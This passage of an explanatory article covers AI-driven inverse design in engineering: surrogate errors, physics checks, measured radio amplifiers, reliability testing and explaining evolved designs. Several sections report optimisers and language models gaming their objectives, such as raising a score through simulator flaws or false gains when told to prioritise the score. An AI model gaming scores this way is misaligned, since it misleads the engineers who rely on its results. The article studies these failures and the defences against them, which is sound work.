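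The problem is easy to express as an inequality, which *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) applies to laser pulses for fusion experiments:

true miss ≤ predicted miss + surrogate error.

If a pulse has a predicted miss of 1 unit and the surrogate's error on that pulse is at most 2 units, the true miss is at most 3 units. This reasoning holds for any pulse, but the average error over ordinary pulses can be far too small to use in place of the error on that particular pulse.

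In *ShapeBench*, Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error in aerodynamic design. Their surrogate for wing sections has an average drag error as low as 0.37% in smooth flow. When they optimised the ratio of lift to drag at a single flight condition, the best design's ratio was off by about 9% compared with the solver XFOIL, and some other designs were off by as much as 18%. These errors aren't directly comparable with the 0.37%, because a ratio can magnify errors in drag. Designs that had to work under several flight conditions had errors of at most 2.67%, probably in part because an error that helps a shape at one speed may not help it at another.

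In the same benchmark's car problem, every optimiser produced designs with very low reported drag but unrealistic, drooping rear ends. Automatic checks, interpreted by a language model, flagged these designs as probably exploiting errors in the simulator. Fazliani and colleagues could not measure how much of the low drag was false because the benchmark has no full flow solver for cars.

One defence is to estimate how reliable the surrogate is for each design and run the solver when the estimate is low. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) measures how far each design lies from the training data and requires a solver evaluation if the distance score exceeds 0.6. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) instead makes confidence a constraint, accepting an aircraft design only if the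 surrogate is reliable in the conditions the aircraft would reach during its manoeuvres.

Known physics can also reveal a bad prediction. Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, designed patterned metal surfaces that pass some radio frequencies and block others. Requiring the patterns to be symmetrical still left about 35 trillion possibilities, and they had solver results for 10,000. For these surfaces, the transmitted wave T and the reflected wave R, as fractions of the incoming wave, must satisfy T = 1 + R. The surrogate predicts both T and R, so a program can add up how far its predictions deviate from this equation and send doubtful designs to the solver.

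A search with the surrogate alone succeeded less than 10% of the time. With the physics check and the solver, it succeeded more than 50% of the time and used about a tenth of the computation needed with only the solver. A prediction can still satisfy the rule T = 1 + R and be wrong. For example, if the surrogate shifted both curves in frequency by the same amount, the rule would still hold everywhere.

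All of these methods trade computation against the freedom to explore new designs. A strict penalty for leaving the training data keeps the search near familiar designs, which defeats much of the purpose if the aim is to find a new one. Sending unfamiliar designs to the solver takes more computation but keeps them available. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues did this for their gravitational-wave detectors and also retrained the surrogate on the corrected results. Even then, the search can exploit errors in the solver itself.

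### Second solvers and manufacturing limits

A second solver can expose the first one's errors if the two are unlikely to share them. Ideally, they were written by different people and use different numerical methods. Checking a surrogate against the solver that supplied its training data can reveal the surrogate's errors but not the solver's. A second ray tracer might have exposed the problem with the solar slivers, but it would have missed the one with the floating panels because it too would have simulated only light.

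Engineers should also keep the second solver out of the search. If its results guide the choice of new designs, the search can start to exploit errors that both solvers share, or designs on which their errors cancel. Even using the second solver only to choose among finalists brings back some of the earlier effect. If engineers send it ten equally good finalists and choose the one that scores best, that score will be too high by about 1.5 times the second solver's typical error. They can avoid this by choosing the winner beforehand and using the second solver only to check it.

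Manufacturing limits remove some exploits before any solver runs. A minimum thickness would have excluded the solar slivers, and a minimum feature size removes checkerboards. The device has to be manufacturable anyway, so these limits exclude few designs that anyone could build. They don't help when the simulator is wrong about ordinary-looking shapes, such as wing sections whose lift-to-drag ratio it overestimates.

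### Several physical checks instead of one score

A single score can rise while some physical condition gets worse. *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened when language models chose each step in three simulated optical experiments. The tasks were to shape a laser beam, measure a surface by projecting patterns onto it, and reconstruct the phase of light from interference fringes.

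Some models received only a performance score, while others also received residuals, which each measure how far the experiment is from meeting one physical condition. The researchers judged true performance against a reference withheld from the models. They counted a false gain whenever the score rose by more than its normal variation but true performance did not improve.

| Feedback | False gains with a neutral instruction | False gains when told to prioritise the score |
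|---|---|---|
| Score only | 23.6% | 39.0% |
| Score and residuals | 0.9% | 1.9% |

These rates come from 7,486 decisions on 90 problems. In the beam-shaping task, the score did not fully account for light outside the target area, so a model could raise the score while sending more light there. A residual measuring this misplaced light revealed the problem.

Keeping the residuals separate also reduced false gains. In another comparison, their rate was 39.5% with the score alone, 11.6% when a single number combined all the violations, and 2.3% with separate residuals. A combined number can improve even as one of its parts gets worse, and it doesn't show which condition needs attention.

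The score could be worse than no guidance. In the surface-measurement task, Xu and colleagues compared each chosen action with five alternatives. Models that saw only the score picked the best of the six actions 2% of the time, compared with 17% for random choice. With residuals, they picked it 34% of the time, although this comparison used only three groups of problems.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the residuals rather than the language models' skill in using them. A fixed rule given the same residuals used nearly as little of the experimental budget as the models did. Specialised methods also achieved slightly better final performance.

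The low rates apply only to failures that the residuals cover. Someone had to realise that misplaced light mattered before writing a check for it. The hidden reference was also part of the simulation, so the rates don't include errors in the simulation. When the team tested one beam-shaping design on real equipment, the spots of light were 0.67 units wide, compared with 0.59 in the simulation and a target of 0.50.

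### Knowing when the last exploit has gone

Brenner and colleagues repeated their cycle of searching, inspecting and patching until Antigravity and a human expert found no more violations. That is a sensible stopping point, but the exploits they had caught were easy to notice because panels hung in the air and scores were far too high. An exploit that raised the score of a normal-looking structure by 3% would be much harder to see.

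Changing the search method is unlikely to solve the problem. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour from several branches of machine learning. In many of them, a system exploited a flaw in its objective or broke an intended constraint. An earlier collection described similar behaviour in evolutionary algorithms. Both collections consist of selected anecdotes, so they show that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

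Some of the best evidence comes from limits that don't depend on the simulator. A solar structure can't absorb more sunlight than enters the box around it. For a box with a square base of side a and height H, the direct sunlight entering is

I·[a²·sin α + a·H·cos α·(|sin φ| + |cos φ|)],

where I is the strength of the sunlight, α is the sun's height above the horizon and φ is its direction relative to the sides of the box. Take a box as tall as it is wide, the largest that the search's instructions allowed. With the study's own formula for I, the total over the June day in Boston is about 2.2 times the light that falls on the base. A flat panel reflects about 16% of its light, so even a structure that absorbed everything would collect only about 2.6 times as much energy as the flat panel.

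The floating structures scored about 4. If that figure refers to the same box and day, it exceeds the limit on how much light any arrangement of panels inside the box could collect. In that case, the missing supports can't fully explain the score, and the simulator must also have counted some light twice or included light from outside the box. The cavity's score of 2.30 is below the limit, so it is physically possible, but the limit is too loose to confirm a 2.9% gain.

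Engineers can also test the inspection by planting known faults. Xu and colleagues put three faulty strategies through their validation process, and it rejected all three. This is limited evidence, because a process that misses 30% of faults would still catch all three about a third of the time.

If engineers inspect 100 randomly chosen winning designs and find no exploits, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such winners contain an exploit that their inspection would detect. This figure applies only to the search that produced those winners. A longer search or a more capable model may find simulator errors that the earlier search never reached, so engineers would need to inspect a new sample.

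## Building and testing the device

Measurements of a built device don't depend on the solver, so errors in the solver can't make the device look better than it is. But a measurement covers only one copy of the device, and a disappointing result doesn't show which part of the design caused it. Radio circuits illustrate both points well, because several groups have built AI-designed ones and published the measurements.

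### The Princeton radio chips

A radio chip contains transistors, which amplify signals, and patterns of metal that carry, split and combine them. At tens of gigahertz, the exact shape of the metal strongly affects how a signal passes through it. Engineers usually start from standard shapes, such as spirals and straight lines, and adjust their dimensions. Sengupta's group at Princeton instead divides the area into square pixels and uses a program to select which ones to fill with metal.

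In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design...*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented this as a general method for antennas, other metal structures and whole amplifiers. *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits*, a 2024 conference paper by Karahan, Liu and Sengupta, sets out the steps for structures with three ports (the points where signals enter or leave). The grid has 25 × 25 pixels in a square 0.4 mm wide, which allows about 10¹⁸⁸ patterns.

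The surrogate is a convolutional neural network, a type developed for images, and takes the pattern as a picture. It predicts the S-parameters, which give the strength and phase of the wave leaving one port when a wave enters at the same port or another. A three-port structure of this kind has six distinct S-parameters at each frequency. Each S-parameter has a real and an imaginary part, and the network predicts all six at nine frequencies from 24 to 80 GHz, so it outputs 6 × 9 × 2 = 108 numbers.

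The group trained the network on random patterns, first with roughly 200,000 quick simulations on a coarse mesh and then with a second large set on a fine mesh. The fine simulations alone were too few to produce a good predictor. In a test on about 10,000 patterns, the average error for each S-parameter was at most about 0.28. An error that size is large for quantities whose magnitude can't exceed 1, so it made sense to recompute the finished designs with a solver.

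A genetic algorithm, which creates new designs from the better ones in each generation, then searches for a pattern with the target S-parameters. Each generation has 4,096 patterns, and the best eight pass to the next unchanged. To produce each of the others, the program draws 256 patterns at random, combines the two best and flips some pixels. A generation takes about three seconds, so the program can assess about 400,000 patterns in five minutes.

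The group used this method to design two networks in a two-stage amplifier, one that divides the input signal and one that combines the outputs. The network between the stages had a conventional layout. The finished chip's gain peaked at 17.5 dB, a 56-fold increase in power, and stayed within 3 dB of the peak from 23.6 to 37.3 GHz. Karahan, Liu and Sengupta report "good agreement" between the measured curves and a simulation of the whole chip, but they do not quantify the difference.

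Comparing the measured curve with the simulated one tests the solver, because the solver, not the neural network surrogate, produced the simulated curve. The curves could match even if the surrogate was poor, as long as the solver had filtered out its mistakes before the chip was made.

The Princeton group had measured such a chip before. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) describes an amplifier intended for 30 to 100 GHz. The finished chip kept its output power within 3 dB of the maximum from 30 to 94 GHz, with an efficiency of 16% to 24.7%. In 2025 the group began automating more of the circuit design. Zhou, Karahan and colleagues demonstrated amplifiers between 30 and 120 GHz in *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs* (2025). In *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement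 learning and Inverse Design* (2025), a program trained by trial and error chooses the circuit's arrangement and component values, and inverse design supplies the metal structures. The group also built and measured chips designed this way.

Published chips are a favourable sample, since a chip that doesn't work is less likely to be published, but they do show that some of these odd-looking patterns work in silicon. A group at the University of Southern California has found the same with another method. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes the group's program, which flips pixels across up to seven metal layers and runs a full simulation after each change, so there is no surrogate model to exploit. A commercial foundry made the chips, and they work, although their designers say they can't explain why.

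### A Doherty amplifier, simulated and measured

*Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner* (Zhou, Chang and Widén, 2026), from Tampere University in Finland and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, gives a more detailed comparison. The team built two Doherty amplifiers, a type common in mobile-phone base stations. A Doherty amplifier has a main transistor that works all the time and an auxiliary one that turns on at high power. A metal network, the combiner, merges their outputs and determines the electrical load on each transistor. The design is meant to waste little power when the signal is weak, because modern signals are usually far below their peaks.

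The team spent about 129 hours simulating 77,000 random patterns on a 15 × 15 grid, then trained a network on the results. A genetic algorithm then found two quite different patterns for the same target. The team put each on a circuit board with identical input circuits and measured both at 2.75 GHz. Efficiency here is the share of supply power converted to radio power, and "9 dB back-off" means about an eighth of maximum output.

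| | Simulated, both boards | Measured, board 1 | Measured, board 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak efficiency | above 78% | 74% | 76% |
| Efficiency at 9 dB back-off | above 60% | 55% | 51% |
| Maximum output | above 26 W | 26 W | 30 W |

Both boards work well, and their efficiency at low power is among the best for amplifiers of this kind. But the simulation overestimated efficiency, more so at back-off than at the peak. This matters because the lost power becomes heat. An amplifier with efficiency η produces 1/η − 1 watts of heat for each watt of output. That is 0.67 W at 60% efficiency and 0.96 W at 51%, so at back-off the second board produces at least 44% more heat per watt of output than in simulation.

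Zhou, Chang and Widén do not identify the cause of the shortfall, which could be the transistor models, the board material, the etching of the pattern or the measurement. With weak test signals, the measured curves followed the simulated ones closely, which suggests that the metal pattern behaves roughly as intended and that the transistor models are a plausible cause. This is only limited evidence, because the auxiliary transistor is off when the signal is weak, so the test covers only one of the combiner's two states.

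The team also tested the amplifiers with a 5G-like signal, which is closer to real use than a steady tone and revealed a problem that a steady tone would not have. Without correction, the amplifiers leaked a good deal of power into neighbouring channels, about −25 dB relative to the wanted signal. Distorting the input in advance to cancel the amplifiers' own distortion reduced this to about −61 dB.

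Overlapping teams have since built more of these amplifiers. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners*, measured peak efficiencies above 71.2% on two boards between 2.6 and 2.8 GHz, and up to 64% at 6 dB back-off, a quarter of full power. A wider-band variant, described in *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026), reached 51% to 63% at the peak and 48% to 54% at 6 dB back-off from 1.9 to 2.5 GHz. Its measured response matched the simulation except for a slight frequency shift at the top of the band.

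### Repairing a design that misses its target

When a conventional circuit misses its target, an engineer can usually guess which component to change because each has a known function. A pixel pattern has no such components. Zhou and Sengupta (2026) write in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* that there is no established way to find out what went wrong if a pixelated design performs differently after fabrication.

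Claude Opus 5.5 received seven patterns that had failed their specifications in simulation. It had no tools, and it could change at most twelve tiles and ask for five simulations. It improved all seven patterns and brought five within specification. In one, it concluded that a large patch of metal was connected only to ground, and it changed two tiles to connect the patch to the signal path instead. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 dB to 0.42 dB, and the solver gave 0.46 dB.

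Zhou and Sengupta did not run a simple search with the same five simulations for comparison, and it might have done as well. They also did not build any of the repaired patterns. A real chip poses a harder problem than their test did, because a solver that failed to predict the fault may not reproduce it, in which case the model would have to work from the measured curves.

### How many trials a claim needs

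Two working Doherty boards show that the design can work. They say little about how often it will, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a device works in each trial with probability R, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is Rⁿ. If that chance is very small for some value of R, then n straight passes are good evidence that the real reliability is higher. For confidence C, engineers require Rⁿ to be no more than 1 − C, which gives

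n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

rounded up. For 95% confidence in a reliability of 99%, n is 299. For 99.9% it is 2,995. Each extra nine costs ten times as many trials. A single failure also raises the price: if engineers decide beforehand to allow one failure, 95% confidence in 99% takes 473 trials instead of 299.

Solving the formula for R with n = 2 and C = 95% gives 0.22. The two successes alone therefore support only the claim that more than about 22% of boards made to these designs would work. Engineers would reasonably expect a far higher share, based on their long experience with circuit boards rather than on these two measurements.

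Some devices have to be far more reliable than this. Aviation authorities expect a failure that could destroy an aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT), and setting this to 5% gives T ≈ 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion hours therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours. That is about 342,000 years for one device running continuously, or 34 years for 10,000 devices.

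In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that no practical amount of testing can establish such a low failure rate. They found that the problem remains even with models that extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as its faults are fixed.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. They asked what someone should believe who began with no opinion about the failure rate. If all rates seem equally plausible beforehand, the chance of surviving another t hours after T failure-free hours is

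T / (T + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the device has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good development practice, earlier products and formal proof. They judged that none of it could justify claiming a chance of failure as low as one in a billion, and they advised caution about building systems that depend on such a claim.

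Both papers are about software, which doesn't wear out and fails only because of design mistakes. Their reasoning also applies to design mistakes in hardware, and those are the mistakes that matter most when a program has produced the design.

### Ways to need fewer hours

Engineers have several replies to these figures. One is to speed up the test. Many kinds of ageing in chips run faster when the chip is hot, by a factor of

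exp[(E/k)·(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)],

where T₁ is the temperature in use and T₂ the temperature in the test, both in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is an energy that depends on the ageing process. With E = 0.7 eV, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C. The three billion hours shrink to about 39 million, which 10,000 chips could complete in just over five months. This is a real saving, but it applies only to ageing processes whose E someone knows. Heat does nothing to speed up the arrival of an unusual input signal that the design can't handle.

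Engineers don't start from complete ignorance about a design, but testing adds little to their initial confidence that it is free of flaws that rarely cause failures. Suppose they are 90% sure that a design has no serious flaw, and they run it for 50,000 hours without a failure. If the possible flaw would cause a failure every 10,000 hours on average, the chance that it is present falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. If it would cause one every 10 million hours, the chance stays close to 10%, even though that failure rate would be a hundred times too high for an aircraft. Nearly all of the confidence that the design has no such flaw must therefore come from the original 90% estimate. The record of earlier versions can support that estimate for a new version of a familiar amplifier, but a pixel pattern with no predecessor has no such record.

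The third reply is redundancy. If two channels each fail about once in 32,000 hours and their failures are independent, they would fail together only once in a billion hours, and testing each channel would take about 95,000 failure-free hours. But if just 1% of one channel's failures also bring down the other, the pair fails about once in 3 million hours. Copying a flawed layout gives no protection against the flaw, because every copy has it. Separate designs help more, but Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain. Butler and Finelli pointed out that testing whether failures are independent at this level of reliability would take as long as testing the whole system.

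Mass-produced devices accumulate operating hours quickly once people start using them. Ten million phones, each used for an hour a day, accumulate three billion hours in 300 days. By then, the users have already been exposed to any failures. For a device that can do serious harm, engineers therefore combine tests with other evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the device is acceptably safe.

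### Choosing the test conditions

All of these formulas treat each trial as a random sample of real use. Suppose an amplifier fails below −20 °C and spends 2% of its working life at such temperatures. If engineers drew 299 trials at random from real use, the chance that none would include the cold is about 0.2%. If they ran all 299 trials in a warm laboratory, the amplifier would pass every one, and the formula would give 95% confidence in a reliability of at least 99%, although the true figure is 98%. Running more trials in the same laboratory would increase the calculated confidence without testing the amplifier in the cold.

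Zhou, Chang and Widén kept the supply at 28 V throughout their measurements and report no measurements at different temperatures. That is normal for a first prototype, but a circuit in use has to cope with variations in manufacturing, voltage and temperature. According to *End-to-End AI and Transfer Learning-Based Power Amplifier Synthesis*, most AI methods for designing circuits at these frequencies still target a single set of conditions or rely on computationally demanding simulations of several.

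Experience helps engineers choose tests for a familiar device. They know that solder joints crack under repeated heating and cooling, so they test the joints that way. Nobody has comparable experience with pixel patterns. Some tiles in a pattern touch only at a corner, where a slight etching error could widen or break the connection. In *K-TRAIL*, Saha, Newell and colleagues (2026) show a layout in which adding a single pixel substantially changes how much of the signal passes through. Some corners may matter this much and others hardly at all, and an engineer who doesn't know how the pattern works can't tell which to test. Zhou, Chang and Widén reduced the risk from etching errors at corners by making neighbouring tiles overlap by 20%.

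The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering reports in *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* that its own inverse-designed microwave devices keep performing well despite small manufacturing variations. Other designs may be less tolerant; Thompson's evolved circuit worked less well when he moved it to a second chip. Measuring several copies, preferably from different production batches, is a direct way to test whether a design tolerates these variations.

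The conditions of use can also change after the tests. NASA's Space Technology 5 mission put three small satellites into orbit in 2006 with antennas that an evolutionary program had designed. The team had already built and tested an earlier evolved antenna when NASA changed the planned orbit, which changed the directions in which the antenna had to radiate. The program produced a new design, and the team had a prototype within about a month. The new antenna needed its own measurements because the earlier ones, though still accurate, described a different design.

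## Working out how an unexplained design works

A test shows how a device behaves under the conditions tested. Someone who knows how the device works can often predict what it will do in other conditions, and can say which of them are worth testing. A search algorithm produces a design without explaining how it works, so people have to work that out from the finished device.

### A circuit evolved on a real chip

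In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a 10 × 10 corner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with 64 × 64 cells that software can reconfigure. Each cell computes a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours.

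Thompson explains in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that the task would be trivial with a clock or a few external parts to time the tone, but he provided neither. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 such cells could not do the task.

A string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of the chip's cells. A genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings and tested every string on the chip itself, without a simulator. The chip received ten half-second tones, five of each frequency in random order, and the algorithm scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. Each new generation kept the best string and added 49 new ones, bred mostly from the higher scorers. At about five seconds per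 string, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

None of the first 50 strings could do the task at all. After 2,550 generations, the circuit's output waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500 the output looked right apart from rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100.

Digital designers normally allow feedback between gates only at controlled moments, so that every gate has time to settle at 0 or 1. Thompson did not impose this rule, so the search could use the cells as amplifiers with continuously varying voltages, which is what they physically are. The resulting circuit was very small, but it depended on the physical state of the chip. At 31.2 °C, the output was steady at 5 volts for tones above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for tones below 1.6 kHz, which left a good margin for both the 10 kHz and 1 kHz tones. Thompson then heated the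 chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening. In the heat, the output flickered during the 10 kHz tone, so the upper threshold must have risen from 4.5 kHz to more than 10 kHz. In the cold, it flickered during the 1 kHz tone. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had been exposed to during the experiment.

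When Thompson moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. After another 100 generations there, it performed perfectly again. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type. He planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the search would favour circuits that tolerate such differences.

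### Finding the cells that matter

Thompson first traced every path through the circuit that could lead to the output. About half of the cells and wires were not on any such path. He then looked for the largest set of cells that he could clamp, meaning fix at a constant 0 or 1, without affecting the behaviour. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it and repeated the test. If performance fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another.

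Noise made this difficult. Clamping some cells individually did too little harm for the test to detect, but the circuit was noticeably worse once the program had clamped them all. Thompson had to check these cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch occasional spikes.

Only 32 cells in Thompson's circuit turned out to matter, and some of those had no connected path to the output. One cell computed a result that no other cell received, yet holding that result constant severely impaired the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. An engineer relying on the wiring diagram would have removed them as useless and broken the circuit.

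### How a circuit at rest can measure time

Thompson later studied the circuit with a colleague, Paul Layzell. They first drew it as if it were ordinary digital logic, in three parts. Parts A and B contained feedback loops, but whenever the input was high, the gates cut all these loops and both parts settled within 20 nanoseconds. Part C was a loop that held the output steady.

Next they sent the circuit single pulses and found that the output could change only when the input fell. Within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output went high if the pulse was short and low if it was long. So the circuit measured how long its input had been high, which is 50 microseconds for the fast tone and 500 for the slow one. Yet according to the logic diagram, the circuit was at rest for almost all of that time.

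Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity in the circuit. They routed internal signals, one at a time, to a pin for measurement. The extra wiring sometimes changed or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was working, and none of these signals changed during a pulse. They might have missed changes too brief to reach the pin, so they built a detector for these out of two spare cells, but it registered nothing. The chip's power consumption also fell to its resting level during a pulse.

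They also tried to reproduce the circuit. A simulation never worked, even when they varied the delays and stray capacitances over a wide range. A copy built from separate small chips, with similar relative delays, did not work either. Both copies had the same logic as the original, so whatever stored the length of the pulse must have been a physical property of the FPGA that the copies lacked.

Thompson and Layzell found the most revealing evidence in the circuit's ancestors. They went back to the first circuit in the run whose behaviour depended on frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor had always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored.

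In the final circuit, part A oscillates in one of two similar ways when a pulse ends. Parts B and C turn the difference, which appears in the first 100 nanoseconds, into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this conversion in simulation. The conversion depends on exact delays in the connections from A, and the unconnected cells lie on or beside those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells, so the cells probably fine-tune the delays.

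They never found out how the chip stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out circuit activity, self-heating and metastability (a state in which a logic element hovers between 0 and 1). They guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but could not confirm it.

### Detector layouts that physicists could explain

The layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* were easier to analyse because they existed only in a simulator, where an analyst can remove any part or any physical effect. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari began with a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that transmits nearly all the light is effectively absent, so a program could change the layout by adjusting numerical parameters, of which a 3 × 3 grid has up to 187.

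The team compared the results with Voyager, a planned successor to the current detectors of the American observatory LIGO. To make the comparison fair, they optimised more than 50 of Voyager's own parameters for each target, so that a new design could win only by having a better layout. The largest improvements in sensitivity were:

| Target | Frequency range | Gain over optimised Voyager | Gain over original Voyager |
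|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 | 9.0 |

These are peak values, and the averages across a range are lower. The average gain is 1.6 for supernovae and 4.1 for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can detect the same event 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about 4.1³, or 69, times the volume of space and should record about 69 times as many events.

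To explain a layout, the team first simplified it. They set each mirror and beam splitter to transmit as much or as little light as possible, and kept the new setting if the sensitivity hardly changed. They removed spaces that made no difference. Some cavities (pairs of mirrors between which light bounces) only shifted the phase of the light, so the team replaced each with a single mirror. Then they optimised what was left. The procedure resembles Thompson's clamping, without the noise that troubled him.

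The researchers explained three layouts in detail. They found that most of the layouts they examined feed each arm from its own laser and combine the light at a beam splitter in the corner, whereas LIGO splits the beam of a single laser between two arms. With the lasers in opposite phase, a mirror across one output makes the unwanted laser light cancel at the other output, while the signals from the two arms add up. The general-purpose design needs two 36 W lasers, compared with Voyager's single 152 W laser. When the team put Voyager's arrangement of arms into that design, its response to gravitational waves stayed the same, which suggests that the extra sensitivity comes mainly from the surrounding optics. The physicist Ronald Drever had proposed a similar arrangement to the two-laser one in the 1980s.

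The supernova design contains a 17 m cavity whose mirrors weigh only 10 grams, so light bouncing between them moves them noticeably. To see how this motion affects the detector, the team repeated the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move. They found that the moving mirrors amplify the signal about a thousandfold and the noise only slightly. Physicists already knew this effect, called an optical spring, from the standard LIGO layout, and the new design extends it.

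An explanation of a simplified design doesn't fully apply to the original. For the neutron-star design, the team accepted half the sensitivity in exchange for a layout they could understand. If the loss is the same across the whole frequency range, the 69-fold increase in events shrinks to about ninefold. The published 69-fold figure is for the more complicated layout, which nobody has explained as fully.

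The search had also left out thermal noise, the random motion of mirror coatings caused by heat. The team calculated this noise for the simplified layouts and found it unacceptably high in those with short cavities. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 cm to 5 m and optimised the layouts again. Longer cavities allow wider beams, which reduce the noise. The general-purpose design still needs better mirror coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists further effects the search did not model, including noise from keeping the mirrors aligned and instabilities in which light sets the mirrors vibrating.

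Explaining three layouts took much manual work, and the public collection contains at least 50. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn argue that physicists will need new analysis tools to understand and use such designs.

### Searching in a form that people can read

Krenn had met this problem earlier with experiments on entangled photons, which are particles of light whose properties are linked. His first program for designing these experiments produced long sequences of optical parts, and physicists sometimes took weeks or months to see why a sequence worked. He told Dharna and colleagues that one result puzzled him because he had expected each photon source to emit one pair. Instead, the photons came from a quantum superposition of sources. Krenn recognised this as characteristic of a technique of Leonard Mandel's that nobody had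 connected with this kind of entanglement. Working out why the design worked also revealed that such experiments correspond to mathematical graphs, which are networks of points and lines.

Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues (2020) turned this discovery into a design program called THESEUS in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*. Each point in the graph represents a path that leads to a detector. Each line represents a source that may emit a pair of photons, one into each of the two paths the line joins. The line's colour gives the state of the photons, such as their polarisation, and its weight gives the strength and phase of the source. In many experiments, physicists count only the cases where exactly one photon arrives in every path. Each such case corresponds to a set of lines that together touch every point exactly once.

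Four paths, a to d, are arranged in a ring. Blue lines join a to b and c to d, and red lines join b to c and d to a. Only the two blue lines together, or the two red lines together, touch every path exactly once. So the four photons are either all blue or all red, and if the weights are equal, they are in an equal superposition of both, which physicists call a GHZ state. A reader can check the design in a few seconds by looking at the graph.

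THESEUS starts with every possible line and adjusts the weights to minimise

L = (1 − F) + α·Σ|ω|.

F is the fidelity, which measures how closely the result matches the wanted state (1 is perfect). The second term adds up the sizes of the weights ω and scales the sum by a constant α, so it favours designs with weak lines that the program can remove. Once the fidelity exceeds 0.95, the program deletes a line and optimises again, until it can delete no more.

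One target was a GHZ state of six photons with three colours, for which the initial graph has 135 lines. Physicists had already proved that no arrangement of these sources could produce it perfectly, because unwanted combinations always appear. THESEUS found a graph with one unwanted combination, whose amplitude is ω³ while each of the three wanted ones has amplitude ω. The fidelity is therefore

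F = 3ω² / (3ω² + ω⁶) = 3 / (3 + ω⁴).

Lowering ω from 1 to 0.5 raises the fidelity from 75% to 98% but makes the wanted events a quarter as frequent. Anyone who understands this trade-off can make the fidelity as high as they like by accepting fewer events.

Krenn and his co-authors used the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion for understanding: scientists understand something if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. They met it by extending the six-photon idea to more photons and more colours without running the program again. They did the same with another design, which produces pairs of entangled photons and uses extra detectors to signal when a pair has been created. In such experiments, the detectors often fire when no pair has emerged. THESEUS had arranged two ways for this to happen, with opposite signs, so that they cancelled.

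The search is also fast. It found one kind of quantum gate in a second of computing time, compared with 150,000 hours for an earlier program. But the readability of its results depends on a notation that suits the physics, in which each line has a simple, separate effect. There is no obvious equivalent for the Princeton radio chips, where the effect of a metal pixel depends on the pixels around it.

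### Programs that generate families of designs

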